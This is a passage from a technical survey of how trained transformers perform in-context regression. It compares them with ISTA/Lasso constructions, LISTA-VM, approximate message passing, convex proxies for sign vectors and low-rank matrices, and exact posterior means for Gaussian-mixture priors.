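An attention layer can compute this kind of sum. At each position, it adds up "value" vectors from other positions, weighted by scores that depend on inner products between a "query" vector and "key" vectors. If the query contains the current weights $w$, and $x_i$ serves as both key and value for each example, the layer can produce the gradient and add it to the stored weights. Attention can take similar steps in a space of functions, which is relevant to Gaussian processes.

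Each attention layer is followed by a small feed-forward network that acts on each position separately, usually with the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)=\max(u,0)$. Two such units per weight give soft-thresholding exactly:

$$S_\theta(u)=\mathrm{ReLU}(u-\theta)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-u-\theta)$$

Each layer in a stack can therefore carry out one step of ISTA. *Transformers as Statisticians* uses this idea with at most two attention heads per layer, where a head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses four heads, two for the term $w^\top x_i$ and two for $y_i$. The heads come in pairs because their attention scores pass through a ReLU and so can't be negative, and subtracting one head from the other restores the sign.

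Both constructions replace the softmax of standard attention, which makes the scores positive and sum to one. They also reserve space at each position for a running copy of the weights. A trained transformer with softmax attention may organise its computation quite differently.

### How many layers Lasso needs

*Transformers as Statisticians* proves that a transformer can bring the Lasso objective to within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum with

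$$\left\lceil \beta B^2/\varepsilon\right\rceil+1$$

layers. Here $\beta$ bounds the largest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/k$, and the Lasso solution must have length at most $B/2$. Halving the permitted error therefore roughly doubles the number of layers.

For 20 dimensions, three nonzero weights and 10 examples, $\beta$ is typically about 5.8 and $B^2$ about 12. The formula then gives about 7,000 layers for $\varepsilon=0.01$, whereas the trained models have 12. ISTA usually does better than this worst-case guarantee, but the theorem can't explain the accuracy of a 12-layer network.

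A second theorem in the paper gives a better guarantee by assuming that the data come from a sparse linear function with Gaussian noise. The required depth grows, up to logarithmic factors, as $(B_*/\sigma)^2(1+d/k)$, where $B_*$ bounds the length of the true weight vector and $\sigma$ is the noise level. The error exceeds the noise variance by an amount of order $\sigma^2 s\log d/k$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The required depth goes to infinity as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so the theorem does not cover the noise-free prompts used in most of the transformer experiments.

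Liu and colleagues reduce the depth by letting the solver's parameters depend on the training distribution. The idea goes back to learned ISTA (LISTA), which Gregor and LeCun introduced in 2010. LISTA treats a fixed number of ISTA steps as the layers of a network and trains the matrices in those steps. A later variant, LISTA-CP, uses the update

$$w^{(t+1)}=S_{\theta_t}\big(w^{(t)}-D_t^\top(Xw^{(t)}-y)\big)$$

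with a trained threshold $\theta_t$ and matrix $D_t$ for each layer. These solvers converge fast, but only for the input matrix $X$ used in training. This rules them out for in-context learning, where every prompt has new inputs.

Liu and colleagues propose LISTA-VM, short for LISTA with varying measurements. Its matrix $D_t$ is the prompt's own input matrix multiplied by a trained $d\times d$ matrix $M_t$, so the update adapts to each prompt. The paper proves that a transformer with $L$ layers can implement LISTA-VM and that, with high probability,

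$$\|w^{(L)}-w^*\|\le b\,e^{-\alpha_k L}$$

where $w^*$ is the true weight vector, $b$ bounds the sum of its absolute weights, and the rate $\alpha_k$ improves with the number of examples. An error of $\varepsilon$ now takes a number of layers proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. The two guarantees measure different errors, though. Liu and colleagues bound the distance to the true weights, and *Transformers as Statisticians* bounds the excess in the Lasso objective.

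The faster rate also requires more examples. The theorem assumes noise-free outputs and at least

$$\frac{8(4s-2)^2\,\big(\log d+\log s-\log\delta\big)}{c}$$

examples, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure and $c$ is an unspecified constant. With $d=20$, $s=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to about $5{,}700/c$. Unless $c$ is in the hundreds, the guarantee begins only after 20 examples, when ordinary least squares already recovers the weights exactly. The theorem is more useful in high dimensions, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of $d$.

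### LISTA-VM against trained transformers

Liu and colleagues run each of these solvers for 12 iterations on the noise-free task with 20 dimensions, three nonzero weights and 10 examples. Both transformers have 12 layers. One is a GPT-2 model of the same size as Garg and colleagues' model. The other matches the construction, with width 42, four heads and ReLU attention.

When each test prompt has new inputs, the GPT-2 model has the lowest error, followed by the smaller transformer and then LISTA-VM. ISTA and its accelerated version FISTA come next. The older learned solvers, which were trained on one input matrix, do worst, although they perform about as well as the smaller transformer on that matrix.

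LISTA-VM ends with a prediction error of about 0.68, while LISTA and LISTA-CP stay around 3 even after training on many input matrices. Always predicting zero would give an expected squared error of 3, because three weights each have variance one. LISTA and LISTA-CP have therefore learned almost nothing useful for new inputs.

Dividing by 3 puts LISTA-VM's error at about 0.23 on the scale used earlier, compared with 0.08 for Garg and colleagues' fully solved Lasso with 10 examples. Twelve steps of LISTA-VM therefore give a much larger error than Lasso, and the trained transformers also do better than LISTA-VM, the algorithm meant to explain them. Part of the transformers' advantage may come from training data, since LISTA-VM was trained on 34,000 input matrices in total and each transformer on 64 million prompts.

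In another experiment, the nonzero weights always fall among the first 10 coordinates, in both training and testing. Both transformers improve greatly, but the other solvers barely change. When Liu and colleagues build the restriction into LISTA-VM by setting the other input coordinates to zero, its error drops to about 0.07, similar to the smaller transformer's. The transformers learned this part of the task prior from examples alone, which a general-purpose Lasso solver could not do.

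These results show that the transformers make good use of the training distribution, but not which algorithm they run, because Liu and colleagues compare prediction errors and do not look for LISTA-VM's intermediate weights inside the trained networks.

*Transformers as Statisticians* gives further reason for caution. Its 12-layer model, with the ReLU attention used in the proofs, matched the best standard method on four of five tasks. The exception was sparse regression with 10 examples, where the model beat least squares but matched Lasso only at some penalty values. The paper also proves that pretraining on enough prompts gives near-optimal sparse regression, but the proof assumes that training finds the best weights for the training data.

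### How trained models use their heads

In *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?*, Chen, Zhao and Zou (2024) train transformers on noisy linear functions with 16 dimensions and at most four nonzero weights. They then set the output of one attention head at a time to zero and measure how much the error rises.

One head dominates in each layer except the first, where no head matters much more than the others. To check this, Chen and colleagues keep every head in the first layer but only the most important head in each later one, and train the pruned model a little further. Linear readouts fitted to each layer predict almost equally well in the pruned and original models. A model trained with one head in every layer does worse, so the extra heads in the first layer seem to be useful.

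The importance scores are shares within a layer, so a head can score high even if its layer contributes little. The pruning test is stronger evidence, although the additional training may have compensated for some of the damage.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the network preprocesses the examples and then optimises. The first layer estimates how strongly each input coordinate correlates with the output,

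$$\hat r_j=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}x_{ij}\,y_i$$

and multiplies coordinate $j$ by $\hat r_j$. Later layers run gradient descent on the rescaled examples. If the coordinates are independent, the expected value of $\hat r_j$ is the true weight $w_j$ times the variance of that coordinate. Irrelevant coordinates therefore tend to shrink.

This procedure favours sparse solutions without any threshold. In the original coordinates, each gradient step for weight $j$ is multiplied by $\hat r_j^2$, so weights with weak correlations grow slowly. On a noise-free prompt with fewer examples than dimensions, running the descent to convergence gives the weights that fit the examples and minimise

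$$\sum_j \frac{w_j^2}{\hat r_j^2}$$

This is the posterior mean for a Gaussian prior in which weight $j$ has variance $\hat r_j^2$. The procedure amounts to Gaussian regression with variances estimated from the prompt, and it generally leaves every weight nonzero.

The correlations are unreliable on short prompts. In the 20-dimensional noise-free task with 10 examples, an irrelevant coordinate has a typical correlation of about 0.55, compared with about 1 for a coordinate whose weight is 1. With 17 irrelevant coordinates, some will look important by chance.

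The theory has similar limits. For standard normal inputs and nonzero weights of equal size, Chen and colleagues prove an excess error of order

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{s}{k}+\frac{ds^2}{k^2}\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. This is comparable to Lasso when there are at least as many examples as dimensions, but worse when there are fewer. The proof also needs $k$ to be at least of order $T^2s^3d^{2/3}$ for $T$ gradient steps. For $s=4$ and $d=16$, that is about $400\,T^2$ before an unspecified constant.

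The paper's direct evidence for preprocessing comes from running gradient descent on the first layer's outputs, which gives lower error for models with four or eight heads than for a one-head model. This shows that several heads produce more useful features, but many transformations other than multiplication by $\hat r_j$ could have the same effect.

The theoretical model is also simpler than a standard transformer. It consists only of attention layers without softmax, and its first layer has one head per input coordinate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out the feed-forward networks. The Lasso constructions use those networks for soft-thresholding, the operation that makes the weights sparse. Disabling the feed-forward networks in a trained model would help distinguish between the two accounts.

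### The shrinkage rule of the posterior mean

A solver can also keep the gradient step and replace soft-thresholding with a rule derived from the task prior. Approximate message passing (AMP) makes this possible by adding a multiple of the previous residual to the current one. *AMP-Inspired Deep Networks for Sparse Linear Inverse Problems* (Borgerding, Schniter and Rangan, 2016) explains that, for large random input matrices, this correction makes the input to the shrinkage step behave like the true weights plus independent Gaussian noise of known variance. Each weight can then be estimated separately, and the posterior mean minimizes the expected squared error.

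Suppose a weight is nonzero with probability $p$, nonzero weights are standard normal, and the algorithm observes $r$, the weight plus Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$. The rule is

$$\mathbb E[w\mid r]=\pi(r)\,\frac{r}{1+\tau^2},\qquad \pi(r)=\frac{p\,\mathcal N(r;0,1+\tau^2)}{p\,\mathcal N(r;0,1+\tau^2)+(1-p)\,\mathcal N(r;0,\tau^2)}$$

where $\pi(r)$ is the posterior probability that the weight is nonzero. The table compares this rule with soft-thresholding at 0.5 for $p=0.15$, the proportion in the 20-dimensional task, and noise with standard deviation 0.5.

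| Observed value | Probability nonzero | Posterior mean | Soft-thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 2.50 |

The posterior mean shrinks an observation of 1 much more than soft-thresholding does, because the weight is probably zero. When the weight is almost certainly nonzero, the posterior mean multiplies the observation by 0.8. Soft-thresholding subtracts 0.5 from every observation above the threshold, however large. It can also return exactly zero for a nonzero observation, which the posterior mean never does.

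Soft-thresholding is a sensible choice when the distribution of the nonzero weights is unknown. Borgerding and colleagues note that soft-thresholding with a threshold proportional to the noise comes close to minimising the worst-case error over sparse priors. A transformer trained on a single task prior doesn't need to guard against the worst case over other priors.

At this noise level, an error curve would hardly distinguish the posterior mean from well-tuned soft-thresholding. Averaged over the prior, the posterior mean has a squared error of 0.062 per weight. Soft-thresholding has an error of 0.065 at the best threshold, about 0.68, and 0.072 at a threshold of 0.5.

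The gap is larger when an algorithm applies the rule repeatedly to noise-free examples. Karan, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Unrolled denoising networks provably learn optimal Bayesian inference*, describe how the effective noise in AMP changes from step to step. Without output noise, and as the number of weights grows,

$$\tau_{t+1}^2=\frac{d}{k}\,\mathrm{mse}(\tau_t)$$

where $\mathrm{mse}(\tau)$ is the rule's average squared error at noise level $\tau$. The noise falls to zero if $\mathrm{mse}(\tau)/\tau^2$ stays below $k/d$. With 15% of the weights nonzero, the largest value of this ratio is about 0.43 for soft-thresholding with the best proportional threshold and 0.29 for the posterior mean.

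For 20 weights, these ratios correspond to about nine and six examples. The enumerated posterior mean of the previous section needs only four, so AMP with the Bayes-optimal shrinkage rule still does not match the exact Bayes predictor. The formula describes large problems, and these limits would be less sharp with only 20 weights. Still, the transformer's error with 10 examples is similar to Lasso's, which gives no evidence that it has learned the better rule.

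### Networks that learn the shrinkage rule

Karan and colleagues prove that a network can learn the posterior-mean rule from data. Each layer of their network performs one step of AMP, with a small trainable network in place of the shrinkage rule. Under smoothness and tail conditions on the prior, gradient descent recovers nearly the optimal rule in every layer. As the dimension grows, the network's error approaches that of AMP with the Bayes-optimal rule. The proof requires independent weights, Gaussian inputs and noisy outputs.

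The experiments agree with the theorem. With 500 weights, 250 measurements and a 10% chance that each weight is nonzero, the trained network has a normalised error of $3.2\times10^{-5}$ after 15 layers, compared with $2.9\times10^{-5}$ for AMP with the exact rule. The learned curves also have the same shape as the optimal ones.

This result does not show what a transformer learns, because the network already contains most of the algorithm before training. Karan and colleagues build in the gradient step and the AMP correction, so training only has to find a one-variable function and a noise estimate in each layer. A transformer also has to learn how to combine the examples. The task prior in the transformer experiments is slightly different too, because exactly three weights are nonzero, so the weights are not independent.

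Karan and colleagues also use a different training procedure, training one layer at a time with the true weights as each layer's target. When they trained all layers together on the final error, the network got stuck with worse shrinkage rules. Transformers for in-context regression are normally trained with all layers together and only function values as targets, so the proof does not apply to them.

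One could test for the rule directly by estimating the weights encoded at each layer of a trained transformer. A plot of each weight after the feed-forward network against its value before would have a flat section around zero if the network applies soft-thresholding, and would be a smooth curve if it computes the posterior mean. Chen and colleagues' readouts cannot show this curve because they measure how well each layer predicts the output. The test would fail if the transformer does not store an explicit weight vector.

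## Sign vectors and low-rank matrices

If every weight is +1 or −1, the exact Bayes predictor needs only one noise-free example, whereas the usual convex proxy needs about half as many examples as there are weights. Panwar and colleagues trained one transformer on this task and another on rank-1 matrices. The sign-vector transformer has about the same error as the convex proxy for its task, and the low-rank transformer has lower error than the proxy for its task.

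### The tasks and their convex proxies

The sign-vector task has 20 weights and uses the standard 12-layer model. In the low-rank task, the weights form a 10-by-10 matrix of rank 1, so all its rows are multiples of one row. Panwar and colleagues flatten this matrix into a vector of 100 weights and use a larger model with 24 layers, 16 heads and a width of 512. The prompts for this task contain up to 114 examples.

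For sign vectors, the proxy is the weight vector that fits the examples with the smallest possible largest absolute weight:

$$\min_w\ \max_i |w_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad Xw=y$$

For matrices, the proxy minimises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions, and the rank is the number of nonzero ones. Minimising their sum favours low rank, much as Lasso's penalty on absolute weights favours sparsity.

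Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2010), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, derive both norms, and Lasso's, in the same way. They start from a set of simple objects, called atoms, and use their convex hull (the smallest convex set containing them) as the unit ball of a norm. The hull of the sign vectors is a cube, which gives the largest-absolute-weight norm, and the hull of the rank-1 matrices of unit length gives the nuclear norm. Minimising the norm means inflating the ball from zero until it touches the set of weights that fit the examples. It often touches at an atom, because the atoms are the points that stick out.

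With two weights, the proxy can succeed or fail. For the input $(1,0.5)$, true weights of $(1,1)$ give an output of 1.5, and the proxy recovers them. If the true weights are $(1,-1)$, the output is 0.5, and the proxy returns $(0.33,0.33)$, with the wrong sign on the second weight. The exact Bayes predictor is right in both cases because the four sign vectors give different outputs (1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5).

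### How many examples sign vectors need

The same holds with 20 weights. Two different sign vectors give the same output only if some signed sum of the inputs is zero, which has probability zero for Gaussian inputs. One example therefore determines which of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) vectors generated it, and the exact Bayes error drops from 1 to 0 at $k=1$.

The proxy fails if one can move the weights towards zero, or leave some of them where they are, without changing any output. Since the inputs are Gaussian, the directions that leave the outputs unchanged form a random subspace of dimension $d-k$. A classical result on random subspaces then gives the proxy's chance of recovering the true vector:

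$$\frac{1}{2^{d-1}}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{d-1}{j}$$

This is the probability of at most $k-1$ heads in $d-1$ coin tosses, and it equals one half at $k=d/2$. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the same recovery bound, $d/2$. *Living on the edge* (2013) shows that convex methods in general switch from failure to success around a number of examples set by the geometry of the norm. But *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (2008) proves that a random projection to fewer dimensions always loses some corners of the cube, so with fewer than $d$ examples the proxy always fails to recover some sign vectors.

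The exact predictor needs very precise arithmetic to work from one example, because on average one wrong vector matches the output to within about 0.0002% of the typical output size, $\sqrt{20}$. The last column of the table therefore counts the wrong vectors that match every output to within 10% of the typical size, since a less precise predictor could not exclude them.

| Examples | Chance that the proxy finds the true vector | Wrong vectors within 10% on every example |
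|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002% | about 60,000 |
| 3 | 0.04% | about 200 |
| 5 | 1% | about 0.8 |
| 8 | 18% | under 0.001 |
| 10 | 50% | under 0.001 |
| 15 | 99% | under 0.001 |

Even at this low precision, five or six examples provide enough information. But the transformer's error follows the proxy's curve, which reaches zero only on prompts well beyond that length. Imprecision may therefore explain the errors on the shortest prompts, but between about six examples and the point where the proxy succeeds, the model does not use information available in the prompt.

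The match with the proxy is less informative on short prompts, where the proxy and minimum-norm least squares have similar errors. The proxy's error is about 0.8 with five examples and 0.6 with eight, according to an approximation for large problems, while least squares has errors of 0.75 and 0.60. With more examples, the proxy's error falls steeply, while the least-squares error reaches zero only at the twentieth. The transformer's error follows the proxy's steep fall, so the transformer has certainly learned something about the sign constraint.

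Panwar and colleagues argue that the implied weights resemble least squares on short prompts because the posterior mean is near zero. That explanation applies here only to the empty prompt, because after one example the posterior mean already has 20 entries of size 1.

### Finding the vector

The posterior is easy to write down. It puts probability one on the sign vector that fits. Finding that vector from one example means choosing signs so that

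$$\pm x_1\pm x_2\pm\dots\pm x_{20}=y$$

which is a version of the subset-sum problem: given a list of numbers, find a subset that adds up to a target. Subset sum is NP-complete in general, but 20 numbers are not many. A program can split the inputs into two groups of ten, compute the 1,024 possible signed sums of each group, and look for a pair that adds up to $y$.

Much larger random problems are also tractable. Gamarnik and Zadik (2018), in *High Dimensional Linear Regression using Lattice Basis Reduction*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for weights that are fractions with a common denominator, which include sign vectors. The algorithm builds a grid of points from the data in which the true weights correspond to an unusually short vector, then searches for short vectors. It can work from a single observation if the noise is small enough. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression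 via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2019) extends the approach to noise-free problems whose weights mix rational and irrational values. It concludes that with one measurement, under an explicit condition on the parameters, an efficient algorithm can find whatever the data determine. According to *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021), this line of work also overcomes earlier lower bounds for local search on noise-free discrete regression.

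So the gap between one example and ten is a limitation of convex optimisation, and computational hardness as such does not explain the transformer's performance. However, the lattice methods depend on precision. Their classical guarantees for subset sum use numbers with on the order of $d^2$ bits, or hundreds of bits for 20 weights, while a single-precision number has 24 bits of precision. A network that passes rounded numbers through attention and feed-forward layers is badly suited to such calculations.

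The search is also hard to learn through training, because nearly fitting the example doesn't make a vector nearly correct. A wrong vector whose output is almost exactly $y$ typically has about 10 of its 20 signs wrong. Predicting with it gives an expected error of 2 on the usual scale, twice the error of always predicting zero. A network that has learned a rough version of the search therefore does no better than one that hedges, at least on one-example prompts, and gradient descent has no obvious way to move from hedging to searching. A smooth estimator, by contrast, improves a little with every adjustment. This explanation is based on the structure of the problem, and nobody seems to have tested it on the trained network.

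Müller and colleagues argue that in-context learning is best understood as an approximation to the true posterior, but they also discuss the limits of neural networks as approximators. Sign vectors are a severe case of these limits. With 20 weights, the Bayesian account correctly predicts that the model will exploit the sign constraint, but it gives almost no indication of how many examples the model will need. The convex proxy predicts that number better.

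### Rank-1 matrices

A rank-1 matrix is the product $uv^\top$ of a column and a row. For a 10-by-10 matrix, $u$ and $v$ have 20 entries in total, but doubling $u$ and halving $v$ gives the same matrix, so a rank-1 matrix of this size has 19 free parameters. By the parameter-counting rule, about 19 examples should be enough. The exact number is 20. Because the set of rank-1 matrices is curved, 19 examples leave up to 48,620 candidates, and one more removes all but the true matrix.

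The posterior mean has a form similar to the one for sparse weights. Write each input as a 10-by-10 matrix $A_i$, so that the output is $u^\top A_i v$. For a fixed $v$ this is an ordinary linear function of $u$, with inputs $A_iv$. Let $Z_v$ be the matrix whose rows are these inputs. If both factors have standard normal entries and the prompt holds at most 10 examples, then

$$p(v\mid D)\propto p(v)\,\mathcal N(y;\,0,\,Z_vZ_v^\top),\qquad \mathbb E[W\mid D]=\mathbb E\big[(Z_v^{+}y)\,v^\top\mid D\big]$$

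The vector $v$ has the same role here as the nonzero set did earlier. Because $v$ can take infinitely many values, the sum becomes a ten-dimensional integral, which one can approximate by sampling. With more than 10 examples, most values of $v$ cannot fit the outputs, and the sampler has to find the few that can.

Nuclear-norm minimisation needs more examples. For rank $r$ and size $m$, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a guarantee at

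$$3r(2m-r)$$

examples, or 57 here, half the longest prompt that Panwar and colleagues use. The method usually succeeds earlier. The recipe in *Living on the edge* puts the switch at roughly 35 examples. Between 20 and about 35 examples, then, the data determine the matrix and the proxy usually misses it, which leaves plenty of room for a better predictor.

The transformer's error is lower than the proxy's, so it achieves at least some of that possible improvement. The model therefore can't be computing nuclear-norm minimisation.

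The low-rank model may not be computing the posterior mean. A procedure that alternates between fitting $u$ with $v$ fixed and fitting $v$ with $u$ fixed can also succeed with fewer examples than nuclear norm minimization, and it involves no averaging. Reshaping the model's implied weights into a matrix and computing its singular values could help distinguish the two. On prompts with fewer than 19 examples, the posterior mean is an average of many rank-1 matrices and will generally have higher rank, whereas the alternating procedure always returns a rank-1 matrix.

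Network size also complicates the comparison between the two tasks. The low-rank model has about 75 million parameters by the usual count for this architecture, eight times as many as the sign-vector model. A sign-vector model of that size might also beat its proxy.

### The Monte Carlo comparison

For smaller versions of the tasks, with eight signs and 4-by-4 matrices, Panwar and colleagues estimate the posterior mean by Monte Carlo sampling and find that the transformers' errors agree with the estimates. This seems to be the direct test that the sparse experiments lacked, but for sign vectors it's unclear which posterior the transformer matched.

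The sampler is NUTS, the No-U-Turn Sampler, which uses the gradient of the log posterior density to move through the space of weights. Sign vectors are isolated points, so they have no such gradient. To use NUTS, one has to replace the signs with continuous variables, such as weights drawn from two narrow peaks around −1 and +1, and add some output noise, because without it almost every weight vector has probability zero. Panwar and colleagues name the sampler but do not report a continuous replacement for the signs or a noise level.

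The assumed noise and the relaxation of the signs both affect the posterior. Without noise, the exact error for eight signs is zero from the first example. With noise of about 10% of the typical output, roughly 15 of the other 255 vectors remain plausible after one example, and about one remains after two. A looser relaxation would spread the posterior further. If the sampled posterior mean still has a sizeable error after one example, either it was computed for a version of the task with noise or relaxed signs, or the sampler has not converged. In either case, a transformer that matches it has not matched the exact Bayes predictor for the noise-free prompts.

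A sampler was unnecessary here because eight signs allow only 256 vectors, and a computer can check them all with or without noise.

The matrix comparison is more reliable. The entries of $u$ and $v$ are already continuous, so NUTS needs only a little noise, which barely changes the posterior mean on short prompts. A 4-by-4 matrix of rank 1 has seven free parameters, so the informative prompts have at most seven examples. The sampler could get stuck on prompts near that length, because seven noise-free examples can leave as many as 20 separate candidate matrices. If the noise was small and the sampler moved freely between candidates, the agreement is good evidence that a transformer can approximate the posterior mean on a small low-rank problem.

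### A repeated vector

For the convex recipe, Chandrasekaran and colleagues assume that no atom lies in the convex hull of the others, so every atom is a corner of the hull. Panwar and colleagues constructed a task that violates this assumption. They draw a vector $z$ from $\{-2,-1,1,2\}^{d/2}$ and set the weights to $w=(z,z)$. With $d=20$ there are $4^{10}$ possible weight vectors, as many as there are sign vectors, but only the 1,024 whose entries are all ±2 are corners. Every other vector is a weighted average of corners, since 1 and −1 lie between −2 and 2.

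The transformer trained on this task does better on it than the sign-vector model does on sign vectors. This seems to be a serious problem for the view that transformers learn convex proxies, because the model does best where the proxy's assumptions fail.

The repetition makes the task much easier, though. Since the two halves of the weights are equal, the output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} z_i\,(x_i+x_{i+10})$$

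which is a linear function with 10 unknowns instead of 20. A model that learned to add the two halves of the input could then run ordinary least squares. Its error would be $1-k/10$, or 0.5 with five examples, compared with about 0.8 for the sign-vector proxy. It would recover the weights after 10 examples without knowing that they are whole numbers. Least squares is itself a convex method, and the skewed Gaussian experiment has already shown that transformers can learn which directions a prior favours.

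Norm minimisation still works on the constructed task. When half the entries of $z$ have size 2, minimising the largest absolute weight, applied to the summed inputs, tends to succeed with about seven or eight examples. The entries of size 1 increase the number of examples it needs, but it still needs fewer than least squares.

Panwar and colleagues also tested both models on dense linear functions, where the repeated-vector model did worse than the sign-vector model. This would be explained if the repeated-vector model adds the two halves of each input together, which assumes that the two halves of the weight vector are equal. When the weights are independent Gaussians, a predictor that makes this assumption cannot get its error below 0.5, however many examples it has.

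The repeated-vector result is therefore evidence against only a narrow version of the convex-proxy view, which says that transformers do well only where the recipe's conditions hold. It does not show that the model searches over discrete vectors or averages over them. A better test would keep the repetition but draw $z$ from a Gaussian. If the model trained on whole numbers did equally well on those prompts, it would have learned the repetition but not the rest of the prior.

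## Gaussian-mixture and tree-shaped priors

For sparse weights, nobody compared the transformer with the exact posterior mean, and for sign vectors the comparison used a doubtful approximation. Researchers did compute exact answers for two other non-Gaussian priors. When the prior is a mixture of two Gaussians, a standard transformer matches the posterior mean at every prompt length. The other prior places the possible weight vectors at the leaves of a binary tree, and it helps explain when a transformer benefits from several layers.

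### Two Gaussians and their posterior mean

Panwar and colleagues draw noise-free linear functions in 10 dimensions. The first weight is 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the other nine are standard normal. Each value of the first weight defines one component of the mixture.

Within a component, the problem is Gaussian. Let $u$ hold the first input coordinate of each of the $k$ examples, and let $Z$ be the $k\times 9$ matrix of the remaining coordinates. If the first weight is $c$, subtracting its contribution leaves $y-cu=Zv$, where $v$ holds nine standard normal weights. The component's posterior mean is therefore the minimum-norm fit to what is left:

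$$m_c=\big(c,\;Z^{+}(y-cu)\big)$$

Bayes' rule combines the components. If they have prior probabilities $\pi_+$ and $\pi_-$, and assign densities $p_+(D)$ and $p_-(D)$ to the prompt, then

$$p(f\mid D)=\beta_+\,p_+(f\mid D)+\beta_-\,p_-(f\mid D),\qquad \beta_\pm=\frac{\pi_\pm\,p_\pm(D)}{\pi_+p_+(D)+\pi_-p_-(D)}$$

The densities $p_\pm(D)$ are the marginal likelihoods. Averaging the function's value over the posterior gives the prediction $(\beta_+m_{3}+\beta_-m_{-3})^\top x$, a weighted average of the two component predictions.

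For up to nine examples, both components can fit the prompt exactly. They assign the outputs Gaussian densities with the same covariance $ZZ^\top$ and opposite means, so most terms cancel:

$$\ln\frac{\beta_+}{\beta_-}=\ln\frac{\pi_+}{\pi_-}+6\,u^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}y$$

With equal prior probabilities, the posterior-mean weights are

$$\big(3t,\;Z^{+}(y-3t\,u)\big),\qquad t=\tanh\!\big(3\,u^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}y\big)$$

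The exact Bayes predictor needs a single number $t$ between −1 and 1. It sets the first weight to $3t$ and fits the others by least squares.

In a two-dimensional version, suppose the prompt has one example with input $(0.2,1)$ and output 0.8. The second weight must be 0.2 if the first is 3, and 1.4 if the first is −3. The standard normal density is about 2.6 times as high at 0.2 as at 1.4, so the components have probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28. The posterior mean is $(1.34,0.53)$, although the first weight can only be 3 or −3.

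Each component has nine free parameters, so recovery takes ten examples, with the tenth ruling out the wrong component. This follows the same parameter-counting rule as for sparse weights.

### The transformer's predictions on the mixture

Panwar and colleagues trained the standard 12-layer model on this mixture and tested it on prompts from each component. The model's error almost exactly matches that of the mixture's posterior mean, and its implied weights are almost identical to the posterior-mean weights at every prompt length. The first implied weight starts near 0 and moves towards 3 or −3 as the prompt grows.

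Integrating the formulas above numerically shows how much this match rules out. The errors below are not rescaled, so always predicting zero scores 18.

| Examples | Average probability of the true component | Error of the posterior mean | Error after choosing the likelier component | Error of least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 18.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 13.6 | 17.0 | 16.2 |
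| 2 | 0.83 | 10.4 | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 12.6 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 9.0 |

The predictor in the fourth column infers which component produced the prompt, then solves the regression problem for that component alone. With one example, it does worse than least squares because choosing the wrong component causes a large error. Panwar and colleagues argue that their results challenge the idea that a model first recognises the task and then solves it. They are right about a model that commits to one component, but a network could still estimate the component probabilities in its early layers and blend two solutions later, and its outputs would look the same.

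Panwar and colleagues also tested prompts in which the first input coordinate is always zero. These prompts contain no information about the first weight, so the component probabilities stay at their prior values however many examples they include. The posterior mean for the first weight stays at 0, and so does the transformer's implied weight. Least squares would also return 0, since it gives no weight to an input that is always zero.

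A second model, trained on a mixture with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, removes that ambiguity. On an uninformative prompt, the posterior mean for the first weight is now $3\cdot\tfrac23-3\cdot\tfrac13=1$. The transformer's implied weight is about 1, whereas least squares would give 0 and picking the more likely component would give 3. Random training prompts essentially never have a first coordinate of exactly zero throughout, so the model also handles a kind of prompt it has not seen.

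This is the clearest case so far of a transformer computing a non-Gaussian posterior mean, but it is an easy one because the only non-Gaussian unknown is one binary choice and the answer changes smoothly with the data. The sparse and sign tasks have far more candidates, which the exact predictor must distinguish by small mismatches.

### Larger mixtures

Pathak, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers can optimally learn regression mixture models*, replace the Gaussian components with a finite list of weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_m$ in 20 dimensions. With output noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and equal prior probabilities, the posterior probability of each vector is

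$$p_j\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(w_j^\top x_i-y_i)^2\Big)$$

and the posterior mean is $\sum_j p_jw_j$. They prove that a transformer can compute this exactly. It computes the residuals of every candidate, squares and adds them, applies a softmax, and averages the candidates' predictions. The list never changes, so the network can store it in its weights. A sparse-regression network has no such list and would have to compute a new fit for every candidate set in every prompt.

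Pathak and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on such mixtures, including ones with 5 and 20 vectors, and measured the squared difference between its predictions and those of several algorithms. With noise of variance 1, the transformer's predictions were closest to the posterior mean in every setting they tested, and further from those of a rule that picks the single best-fitting vector. Without noise, the exact predictor's error was several orders of magnitude smaller than the transformer's. The transformer also fell short of the accuracy that noise-free data allow on sparse and sign-valued weights.

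The components can also be different kinds of function. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* tests a GPT-2-style model on noisy prompts drawn from either a linear or a nonlinear family, where the posterior mean has a closed form. The model closely tracks this exact predictor, and after a few examples both approach a predictor that is given the family in advance. The paper proves that, under conditions that include bounded functions, the extra error from having to infer the family falls exponentially with prompt length.

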